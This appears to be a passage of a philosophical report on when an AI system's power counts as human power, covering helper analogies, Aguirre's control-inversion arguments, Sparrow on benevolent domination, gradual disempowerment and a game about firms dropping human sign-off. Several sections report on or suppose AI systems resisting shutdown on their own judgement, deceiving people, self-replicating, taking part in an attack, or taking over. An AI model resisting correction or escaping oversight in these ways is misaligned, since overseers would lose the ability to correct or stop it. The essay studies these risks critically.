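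The guardian is a harder case, because people sometimes want a helper to ignore them. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and disregard anything he said until they had passed the Sirens. When they ignored his pleas, they were carrying out his decision, so their refusal was part of his control. The same would be true of Ruth's guardian if she had knowingly asked him to hold her to her word for a year, but not if he never noticed that people change their minds. An AI system that acquired a fixed copy of its user's goals would be a guardian of this second kind, even if the copy was perfect when it was made.

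The predictor is the hardest case because Ruth's wishes affect the outcome even though she never makes a choice. Pettit would say that the unconscious patient has control when her doctors follow her wishes, and the predictor does much the same for Ruth. But by Barry's arithmetic, Ruth is only lucky, because she gets what she wants 95% of the time without doing anything.

*Digital Domination* (2025) discusses a similar case from the other side. A slave will probably adjust what he does to suit his master, because he expects the master to intervene otherwise. The master therefore controls what the slave does, even if he never gives an order or interferes. If the master couldn't intervene, the slave's good guesses about his wishes wouldn't give him control. He would just be lucky to live with someone who did as he liked.

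We would treat the predictor in the same way. If Ruth has 30 days to cancel the sale, she controls what happens to the house, though in 19 cases out of 20 she doesn't need to use that control. If the sale is final as soon as the predictor acts, whether she gets the outcome she wants is a matter of luck.

An intent-aligned system could resemble any of these helpers, because "what she wants" is ambiguous. It could mean her instructions, the goals she once had or what she would ask for next. It could also include things she never meant the system to do. For example, an employer might want someone to look after her ageing parents, but she would be surprised if her accountant went to their house to do it.

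Christiano usually has in mind what a person would prefer on reflection, so an aligned system could behave like the trustee. Suppose its user tries to switch it off, but it judges that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Critics pointed out that it would then resist her, whether its judgement was right or wrong. Christiano replied that a system that understood people well enough should be right on average. He added that, for robustness, developers may want systems to accept correction in every case, even where a person would prefer otherwise on reflection. That addition is essential if the system's power is to count as hers, because a system that resists her based on a theory of what she would want is using its power against the only choice she has made.

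### A test for counting

These cases suggest testing whether the outcome would follow the person's wishes if she changed her mind, if she understood the options, and if she withdrew the mandate.

The question about changing her mind is the easiest to test. Ruth could tell her helper to sell the house, then tell him to keep it, and see what he does. A user could test an AI system the same way on small decisions before trusting it with large ones.

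A system can do what she says while shaping what she says, and we can detect this by asking what she would choose if she understood the options. Suppose it shows her only the low valuations, so she decides to keep the house, and the system keeps it. It would have sold the house if she had said so, so the outcome does depend on her choice, but the system influenced that choice by selecting what she saw. If she would have sold the house after seeing all the valuations, the power over this decision is mostly not hers. Persuasion makes this harder to judge, because a system that talks to someone every day may change her goals as well as her beliefs. She may be glad of the change, as people often are when a friend convinces them of something. We would ask whether she would still endorse it if she knew how it came about.

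People can understand their options without following the AI system's reasoning. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. They can judge this from its track record. A patient can choose a knee surgeon by how well earlier patients walk, without knowing anything about surgery. But people have to be able to assess the results for themselves. If an AI system manages a city's water supply and also writes the only reports on water quality, its record may look good even when the water is bad.

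Withdrawing the mandate means taking the task away from the system. This is a separate requirement, because a system could follow every instruction except the instruction to stop. Rost observes that legislatures can delegate power to central banks and courts because they can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. With an AI system far more capable than people, this relationship could be reversed, because the system would understand the people it works for much better than they understood it. Rost therefore requires that an override not depend on abilities that the people in charge of it lack. An off switch would fail this requirement if people needed the system's own advice to know when to press it.

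Rost also argues that when the gap in ability is very large, several safeguards fail together, because people need much the same capacity for oversight to hold a system accountable, contest its decisions and shut it down. So we shouldn't treat the parts of the test as independent. A user who can't tell whether a system's work is good is also unlikely to know when to change her mind or withdraw the mandate.

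How much control Ruth has over the trustee depends on what she is supposed to control. If she can dismiss him, she has some control over who manages the house but still none over what the current trustee does with it. Some legal theorists base a government's authority on this sort of trusteeship. In their view, people needn't have chosen the government, but it has to act in their interests and they have to be able to revoke its power. Rost finds this the most promising theory for giving AI systems a limited role in government, but doubts that people could keep the ability to revoke that role. Even if they could, revocation alone would give them a veto over the arrangement, which is much less than control over everything the system can do.

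### Whether a friendly AI system would still be a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligent AI system would leave people unfree. Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) sets out the argument, which relies on Pettit's theory that freedom is the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices in ways that the other can't control. Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. In Sparrow's view, people living beside a kind but unstoppable AI system would be like well-treated pets.

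It wouldn't be enough for the system to ask people what they wanted and listen to the answers. Sparrow compares the system to a government, which also has to justify itself to its citizens. Citizens who aren't convinced can ultimately overthrow their government, but he doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence.

This is a strong objection to relying on benevolence. A benevolent system does what it thinks is good for people, as the trustee does for Ruth, so they have no more control over it than over an indifferent system. Dependable obedience does give people control. If Ruth tells the secretary not to sell, he doesn't sell, even if he thinks she is making a mistake. Luck cites Samuel Arnold and John Harris, who define power as arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures reliably give the people subject to it control over its use. Under this definition, a system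 that people could reliably direct and stop would not have arbitrary power over them, however strong it was.

Sparrow could answer that obedience is just another thing the system happens to want. If it stopped wanting to obey, people would have no way to make it obey, so they would have control only for as long as it let them. He considers a system designed to be incapable of wanting to act against people's interests, but he doubts that anyone could build one, and he worries that making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. He also questions whether it would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. The worry about permanent mistakes applies less to obedience than to benevolence, since people could correct an obedient system by giving it new orders.

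The remaining disagreement is about whether a reliable disposition to obey is enough to give people control. A general also depends on his soldiers' willingness to follow orders, and nobody denies that he has power. But if one soldier refuses, the others can restrain him. People would have a comparable safeguard if they had many AI systems of similar strength from different developers. If a single system were stronger than everyone else put together, people could rely only on its disposition. They might in fact command its power, but they would have no way to restrain it if they were wrong about its motives.

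Luck's answer to Sparrow is that being dominated by the right kind of agent might not be so bad. He imagines a future in which people have become decadent and decide to wipe out alien civilisations as a precaution. A system that can't act against human wishes would let them do it, while a friendly system with the power to overrule them would stop them. He thinks the future with the friendly system is better, although people in it are less free. Even if he is right, this is no reason to count the friendly system's power as human power, because in his example the system uses that power against what humanity has chosen.

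### Whose power it is

So far Ruth has been the only person affected. When other people are affected too, an AI system's power can count as its user's while reducing other people's power. In Yang and colleagues' simulated grids, an assistant that helped a user often reduced a bystander's influence. The table shows how often this happened under each training objective, with the least capable assistant at the top.

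| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Among the assistants that raised the user's empowerment, the two more capable ones, which could move any box, harmed the bystander less than the one that could only push and pull boxes next to it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to accidentally get in the bystander's way. To explain the gap in the last row, they suggest that an assistant that infers the user's goal may treat the bystander's movements as interference and freeze the bystander to remove it. An assistant that raises the user's empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random when it estimates the user's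 options, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

The harm came about in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. This counted as a loss because the random assistant used for comparison would sometimes have moved the box. Nobody had ordered any of this, and a user might not have noticed it.

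The assistant trained to raise both people's empowerment increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user received somewhat less reward as a result, so at least in these small worlds, part of what the original assistant gave the user had come from the bystander.

People can also use an obedient system against others on purpose. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) assume that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, could dominate humanity if it tried. It might do so to pursue goals of its own, or its operators might use it to do so if it does what they want. A would-be dictator needs a system that carries out his plans reliably, so the same features that make a system's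 power count as its operator's also make it useful for taking power from everybody else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers could in principle escape this dilemma by aligning systems in ways that don't make misuse easier, but argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk. Besides better governance, they recommend making systems robust and using technical measures that limit what a system can do whatever its goals are. How much power one person could gain would also depend on what AI systems other people had. The strategy-stealing argument suggests that a large majority with aligned systems should be able to keep its share of power, but not if attacking is much easier than defending, or if only a few people have such systems.

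One way to reduce misuse is to build AI systems that refuse harmful orders. A refusal also shows where the user's power ends. If a company's AI system won't help a user break into a bank, she can't use it to rob one, however capable it is. If the company could remove that restriction and she couldn't, the company has the power to use the system for robbery. When a user and a company give conflicting instructions, we can tell whose power it is by whose instructions the system follows.

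### When to count it

An AI system's power counts as a particular person's to the extent that she can direct the system, judge its results well enough to know when to redirect it, and take the task back. Her ability to take the task back shouldn't depend entirely on the system's cooperation. If it manages her accounts, for example, she might keep her own copies or have another provider ready to take over. A system with good intentions makes all of this easier, because it will volunteer what she needs to know and won't resist her, but its intentions can't replace her ability to do these things.

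These conditions are usually a matter of degree. Suppose an AI system manages $10 million for Ruth. She can get $4 million back within a week, and the system has committed the other $6 million to projects that nobody can cancel for ten years. If she agreed to those projects with a fair idea of what they involved, they are a use of her power, like any long-term investment. If the system chose them because it predicted that she would approve, she controls only the $4 million for now, even if the prediction was correct.

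To say that a system's power is "humanity's", we would have to add up its users' gains, subtract what bystanders lose, and determine whether people have any say in how those gains and losses are distributed. If one company's executives can direct a system that affects a billion people, the system is under human control, but nearly all of those people have as little control over it as they would over a system that obeyed nobody.

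Counting an aligned AI system's power as human power also affects the calculation of whether control is zero-sum. Suppose Ruth has 2 units of power by herself and her AI system has 8. If the system's power is fully hers, she has 10 units. Adding the system's 8 again, for a total of 18, would be a mistake because the system can't use them against her wishes. If she can direct only half of what it does, she has 6 units and it has 4 of its own. The total is 10 in both cases, so if she gradually lost control of the system, her share would fall from 10 units to 2 while the total stayed the same.

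## Whether more capable AI systems give people control or take it away

Ruth benefits from her AI system's power only as long as she can direct it. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people would lose this ability as AI systems became more capable. He writes that a tool gives its user power, but an AI system increasingly absorbs power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. His main concern is superintelligence, AI that would far exceed people at intellectual work. He thinks the first company or country to build it would not control it for long, if at all.

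In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist, but does nothing else and waits for instructions, would qualify. So even on his view, more capable AI systems of this kind can give people more control.

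### Five conditions of control

Aguirre says people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit what it does, overrule its decisions and switch it off in an emergency. All five conditions concern what people could change, so they describe outcome control. A system that gave everyone what they wanted would not meet them if nobody could stop it.

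Requiring all five conditions sets a high bar. If the finance director can redirect her purchasing agent, cap its spending, cancel its orders and switch it off, she has a great deal of control, even though she fails the first condition because she can't explain how it ranks products. *Keep the Future Human* describes the inside of today's models as inscrutable numbers, so if comprehensibility means knowing how a model reaches its answers, nobody has meaningful control over a chatbot. The condition is more reasonable if it means understanding the results well enough to judge them, as a patient can judge the results of knee surgery.

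Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not meet these conditions with a superintelligence.

### Whether control is a contest

The argument from conflict runs as follows:

1. Controlling a superintelligent agent would put people in conflict with it.
2. The agent would be faster, more strategic and more capable than people, so it would win whatever constraints it started with.
3. Therefore, people would lose control of it.

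Aguirre supports the first premise by saying that control is inherently adversarial, which is true of a prison but not of control in general. When Ruth tells her secretary to sell the house and he sells it, she has full control without overcoming any resistance. If she gave the same instruction to an AI system, a conflict would arise only if the system had a goal that her control would block.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives three conditions that an AI system must meet to rationally try to seize power. It must be able to make and follow plans, have goals that power would help it achieve, and be in circumstances that make the attempt worthwhile, including a realistic chance of success. A superintelligence would presumably be able to plan and would often have a good chance of succeeding. Whether the first premise holds then depends on the system's goals, and a system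 that wanted people to be able to correct it would have no reason to resist correction.

Rost lists three conditions under which a superintelligent agent might accept limits it would otherwise overcome. It might not be capable enough to break them, but this contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Its design might make them impossible to break, but nobody has demonstrated this at that level of capability. Or it might value accepting them, which Rost objects only restates the problem of alignment. That objection is fair against anyone who claims to have solved alignment, but it also means that Aguirre's argument from conflict fails if someone does solve it.

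*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to describe other ways that powerful agents with different goals can coexist without fighting to the end. But these arrangements require both sides to be powerful. As with trade in Bales's argument, people would be safe only while they had something to offer or withhold.

Aguirre also points to evidence that AI systems already seek power, deceive people and resist shutdown. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of such evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered the whole of it, and would generalise to real use.

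Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. The two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against it. No study scored highly on generalising to real use. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours those with striking positive results.

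Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, so their caution doesn't come from opponents of his cause. But their review covers only models from mid-2025 or earlier, so it leaves out newer agents, including the OpenAI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even strong evidence that some agents resist control would show only that their training produced such agents, not that control is inherently a contest.

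Aguirre himself thinks developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence with formally verified systems, whose properties engineers can prove mathematically, if they took extreme care and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually. This would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. But if such a route exists, a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily overcome every set of constraints it starts with, so the second premise is too strong.

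### Speed and complexity under alignment

Aguirre's next argument is meant to hold even if the system shares people's goals perfectly:

1. A superintelligence would think so much faster than people, and with such complexity and depth, that they couldn't keep up with it.
2. People can't meaningfully control something they can't keep up with.
3. Therefore, people would not meaningfully control a superintelligence, even a perfectly aligned one.

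He illustrates it with a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her fast-growing company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff have 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435*. Clark explains that the staff mean well but develop ways around a boss who is slow and often absent, until the company can run without waiting for her.

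But Aguirre says the analogy combines differences in speed with differences in goals. The staff go around the chief executive because they care more about keeping the company moving than about her wish to decide. Perfectly aligned staff would wait whenever she would want them to. The analogy therefore can't show that speed alone defeats control.

Suppose she can answer 100 yes/no questions a day, and her company goes from making 1,000 decisions a day to making 50,000. Her share of the decisions falls from 10% to 0.2%. But her answers can still carry up to 100 bits of information, and if they determine what the company makes and where it sells, they may shape most of the other 49,900 decisions. She may then have lost little of her outcome control despite losing most of her decision control.

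She can't control decisions that can neither wait for her nor be undone. If the staff sign a ten-year contract overnight, she can't overrule them in the morning.

The University of York describes an "automated off switch" for systems too fast for people to supervise directly. Stock exchanges use one to suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. People have control only beforehand, when they choose the limits, so engineers must be confident that the switch will detect undesirable behaviour and act quickly enough. That is feasible for a share price, which is one number. It would be much harder for a superintelligence, because people would have to describe the harmful things it might do, including some that nobody has thought of.

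The same disagreement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Human control principle*, which collects researchers' views. One researcher was comfortable letting a walking machine decide where to put each foot, as long as this didn't conflict with a higher-level command. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought people had already given up control of much of the stock market and electric grid because they can't react quickly enough. Both can be right, because people may set a system's goals but be unable to react in time to prevent a failure.

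Complexity is a harder problem than speed. *What Success Might Look Like* gives the example of Alice, who runs a laboratory with a superintelligent AI system. She can't understand the details of its work, so she asks for help from Bob, a copy of the system assigned to look after her and carry out her plans. If Bob offers her two research programmes and explains what each would mean for patients, she can make a real choice. If he can describe them only in terms she doesn't understand, she may approve whatever he recommends. Bob then has real authority over the laboratory while Alice's authority is only formal, even though he wants only what she wants.

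Bob's explanations also affect what Alice wants. In *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, an online discussion, one participant doubts that control means much unless the superintelligence treats human minds as off limits to its influence. Another replies that people could still control a system that did what they wanted and didn't try to alter their ultimate goals. But any report Bob gives on the research will influence Alice somewhat, so a rule against trying to change her goals wouldn't prevent him from changing them by accident.

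Uuk and colleagues say that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. This seems to contradict Aguirre, but his argument is about people who leave almost everything to a system they can't follow, and their claim doesn't settle whether such people have control. They define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as an inability to predict or steer the system reliably. They also exclude from their study what Yampolskiy's classification calls "delegated control", in which a system acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for commands.

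The post *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* goes further than Aguirre and concludes that even aligned superintelligent agents would probably cause a kind of existential catastrophe. It treats people's autonomy as essential to a good future, which is a judgement about how much decision control matters. Someone who cares mostly about broad goals could accept Alice's situation, as long as she could assess the results and take the work back.

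The second premise is therefore too general. People can control the goals of a system they can't keep up with, but not its irreversible decisions or decisions whose results they can't judge. If these kinds of decisions become more common, Aguirre may still be right about superintelligence.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Aguirre's argument from competition is about what people will do, even if control is possible:

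1. Robust control takes time and money, and it slows AI systems down.
2. Competition rewards those who do without it, and AI systems may be able to spread by themselves.
3. Therefore, on the current path, people won't put robust control in place.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process that requires neither superintelligence nor a power-seeking system. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as what they buy and how they vote, and partly because these institutions can't run without them. A government funded by income tax needs people to work, and it needs soldiers and officials willing to obey it.

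If AI systems take over this work, governments and firms will have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens and often responds to them less. Losing control of one institution can also cause people to lose control of another. For example, firms that earn most of their money from AI could use it to lobby for laws that favour further automation.

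*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of control that no AI system has to plan. This differs from a slow takeover like the one in *On visions of a good future for humanity*, where a superintelligence leaves people free to decide matters it cares less about, then gradually narrows that freedom. Rost describes how unplanned displacement could happen in government, in a scenario in which an AI system solves one problem after another better than officials do, so they pass it more and more of their work. Uuk and colleagues exclude such "passive" loss of control, so the gaps they found in the evidence on deception and self-preservation don't weaken the case that it could happen.

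One reply is that people who own aligned AI systems would keep their influence through those systems. A bus driver who loses her job to a self-driving bus loses the power to strike, but if she owns the bus, she can decide where it goes and keep the fares. If everyone owned such systems, people could lose all their influence as workers and replace it with influence as owners.

The reply works only for people who own enough to keep control. Suppose 1,000 drivers work for a bus company with 10 owners. When the buses drive themselves, the owners still control the company and no longer have to bargain with the drivers. People still direct the buses, but the 1,000 drivers have lost influence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a small group in control of artificial general intelligence could use it to take power covertly, or to persuade a population to accept them as its leaders. They doubt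 that anyone could be trusted with so much power.

Spreading ownership more widely would help the drivers, but ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work or consent might stop protecting their property. Owners who direct their AI systems in detail may also lose business to competitors who don't.

### Two firms that drop human sign-off

A hypothetical game shows how competition can reduce people's influence even when each step increases the influence of those who take it. Two delivery firms use AI systems to set prices and routes, and managers sign off on each change. A firm that drops this sign-off can respond to the market immediately and take customers from its rival. The table shows how much influence each firm's managers have over the delivery market, with firm A's listed first.

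| | Firm B keeps sign-off | Firm B drops sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps sign-off** | 3 and 3 (total 6) | 1 and 4 (total 5) |
| **Firm A drops sign-off** | 4 and 1 (total 5) | 2 and 2 (total 4) |

If B keeps its sign-off, dropping sign-off at A raises the influence of A's managers from 3 to 4, because they direct a larger business. If B has dropped its sign-off, dropping it at A raises their influence from 1 to 2. Each firm's managers therefore gain influence by dropping sign-off, whatever the other firm does. When both firms drop it, neither gains customers from the other, and each group's influence falls from 3 to 2, which reduces the total from 6 to 4.

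Suppose each AI system gains 1 unit of influence when its firm drops sign-off. When firm A does this, its managers and its AI system each gain 1 unit, while B's managers lose 2. When B follows, its managers and its AI system each gain 1, while A's managers lose 2. The total across the market, counting both people and AI systems, stays at 6 units, so control over the market is zero-sum. Each firm saw a positive-sum change because it counted only its own managers and AI system.

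The game assumes managers care about their influence. Real firms mostly pursue profit, so they might drop sign-off even when doing so reduces their managers' influence from the start.

An enforced rule could change the result. If a regulator's penalty takes 1.5 units from a firm's managers whenever the firm drops sign-off, they get 2.5 instead of 4 when the other firm keeps its sign-off, and 0.5 instead of 2 when it doesn't. The managers then do better by keeping sign-off, whatever the other firm does. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a similar rule for AI developers, a hard cap on the computation that anyone may use to train or run AI systems. He thinks this is enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

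Countries can't rely on a regulator above them. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by thezvi, describes a proposal for rival countries to deter one another from building superintelligence, modeled on nuclear deterrence. The proposal would work only if they could detect one another's attempts, just as each delivery firm would have to know whether the other had kept its promise.

When AI systems speed up work, human sign-off takes a larger share of the total time. Suppose writing a program takes nine hours and reviewing it takes one. If an AI system writes it ten times as fast, the job falls from 10 hours to 1.9, and review takes more than half of that. Even if the writing gets faster still, the job can't take less than an hour unless the firm also cuts the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint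 at Anthropic in this way.

That doesn't show that Anthropic has dropped its reviews. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that the company set out in June 2026. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people retain control of the direction, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic sees itself on the second path. It also called for a global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, with compliance that outsiders could verify. In the game's terms, Anthropic is asking for a rule that binds both firms.

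### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI systems can become more capable without taking control from people. It distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to affect the world. An AI system that could run an electricity grid has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. People decide which systems to connect and with what permissions, and they have often used powerful technology to increase their own power.

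They also think that organisations will take decades to adopt AI, because they have to change how they work and learn what they can trust. As AI systems take on more tasks, people will spend more of their work specifying what the systems should do and overseeing them. People can oversee the systems without approving every action by using audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and limited permissions, most of which engineers already use for other technology.

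On this view, the payoffs in the delivery game are wrong, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. Suppose a firm that drops sign-off alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, because its errors drive customers away. If both firms start with sign-off, neither has a reason to drop it. (If both have already dropped it, though, a firm that restores it alone still falls from 2 to 1, so the starting point matters.)

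Driverless taxis support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the taxis. But people could see that injury and knew who was responsible. Customers are less likely to notice or punish a firm that produces good results with less human influence.

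The commercial case for human control also weakens as AI systems improve. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, an AI system was right more often alone than with a person. A firm in that position would make more mistakes if it kept people involved, so competition would no longer give it a reason to do so.

The newsletter Understanding AI published a view similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In this view, generals will keep control of strategic decisions, such as which kinds of targets to attack, even if AI systems fly the aircraft. In another hypothetical example, a chief executive sees an AI system's blueprint for a factory and realises that she left out an important goal. A reader objected that an AI system would eventually be better than people at this too.

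The objection treats choosing a goal as a skill. An AI system might predict what the chief executive forgot better than she could remember it, but if she owns the factory, her claim to choose its purpose doesn't depend on being the best at choosing. She would keep control if she could reject the prediction. But after 100 correct predictions she might stop checking the blueprint, and competitors may get ahead of her if she takes the time to check.

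Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't become power by itself. Aguirre and Kulveit et al. can accept this, since they expect competitive pressure to lead people to hand power to AI systems. So the dispute is about how quickly people will hand it over and whether they will still be able to take it back.

### Two measures from Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. The increase is faster than people who expect slow adoption would predict, but Anthropic builds Claude and has strong reasons to be one of its earliest users. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

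This figure, like the share of a firm's purchases that an agent makes, is most informative about decision control. It can't show whether the amount of research that Claude doesn't lead has fallen, or how much control the supervisors have. Anthropic could test the supervisors' control by giving them deliberately flawed plans, or by having them change the goal and checking whether the research changes with it.

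In another Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used AI models to flag conversations that might lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude sometimes wrote a user's complete message to their partner, and the user seemed to send it word for word.

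About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 had a severe potential to distort their actions. Both kinds of risk were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Even these low rates can affect many people. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 a day with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

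These are mostly estimates of potential harm, because a conversation rarely shows what someone did afterwards. They could overstate the harm if people ignored what Claude told them, or understate it if small influences added up over months. The study also can't test gradual disempowerment. A bus driver could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values in every conversation with Claude, and still lose influence because her employer no longer needed her.

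Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that a person had actually acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. A company that trains its AI systems to win users' approval could therefore reduce users' control while its satisfaction scores rose.
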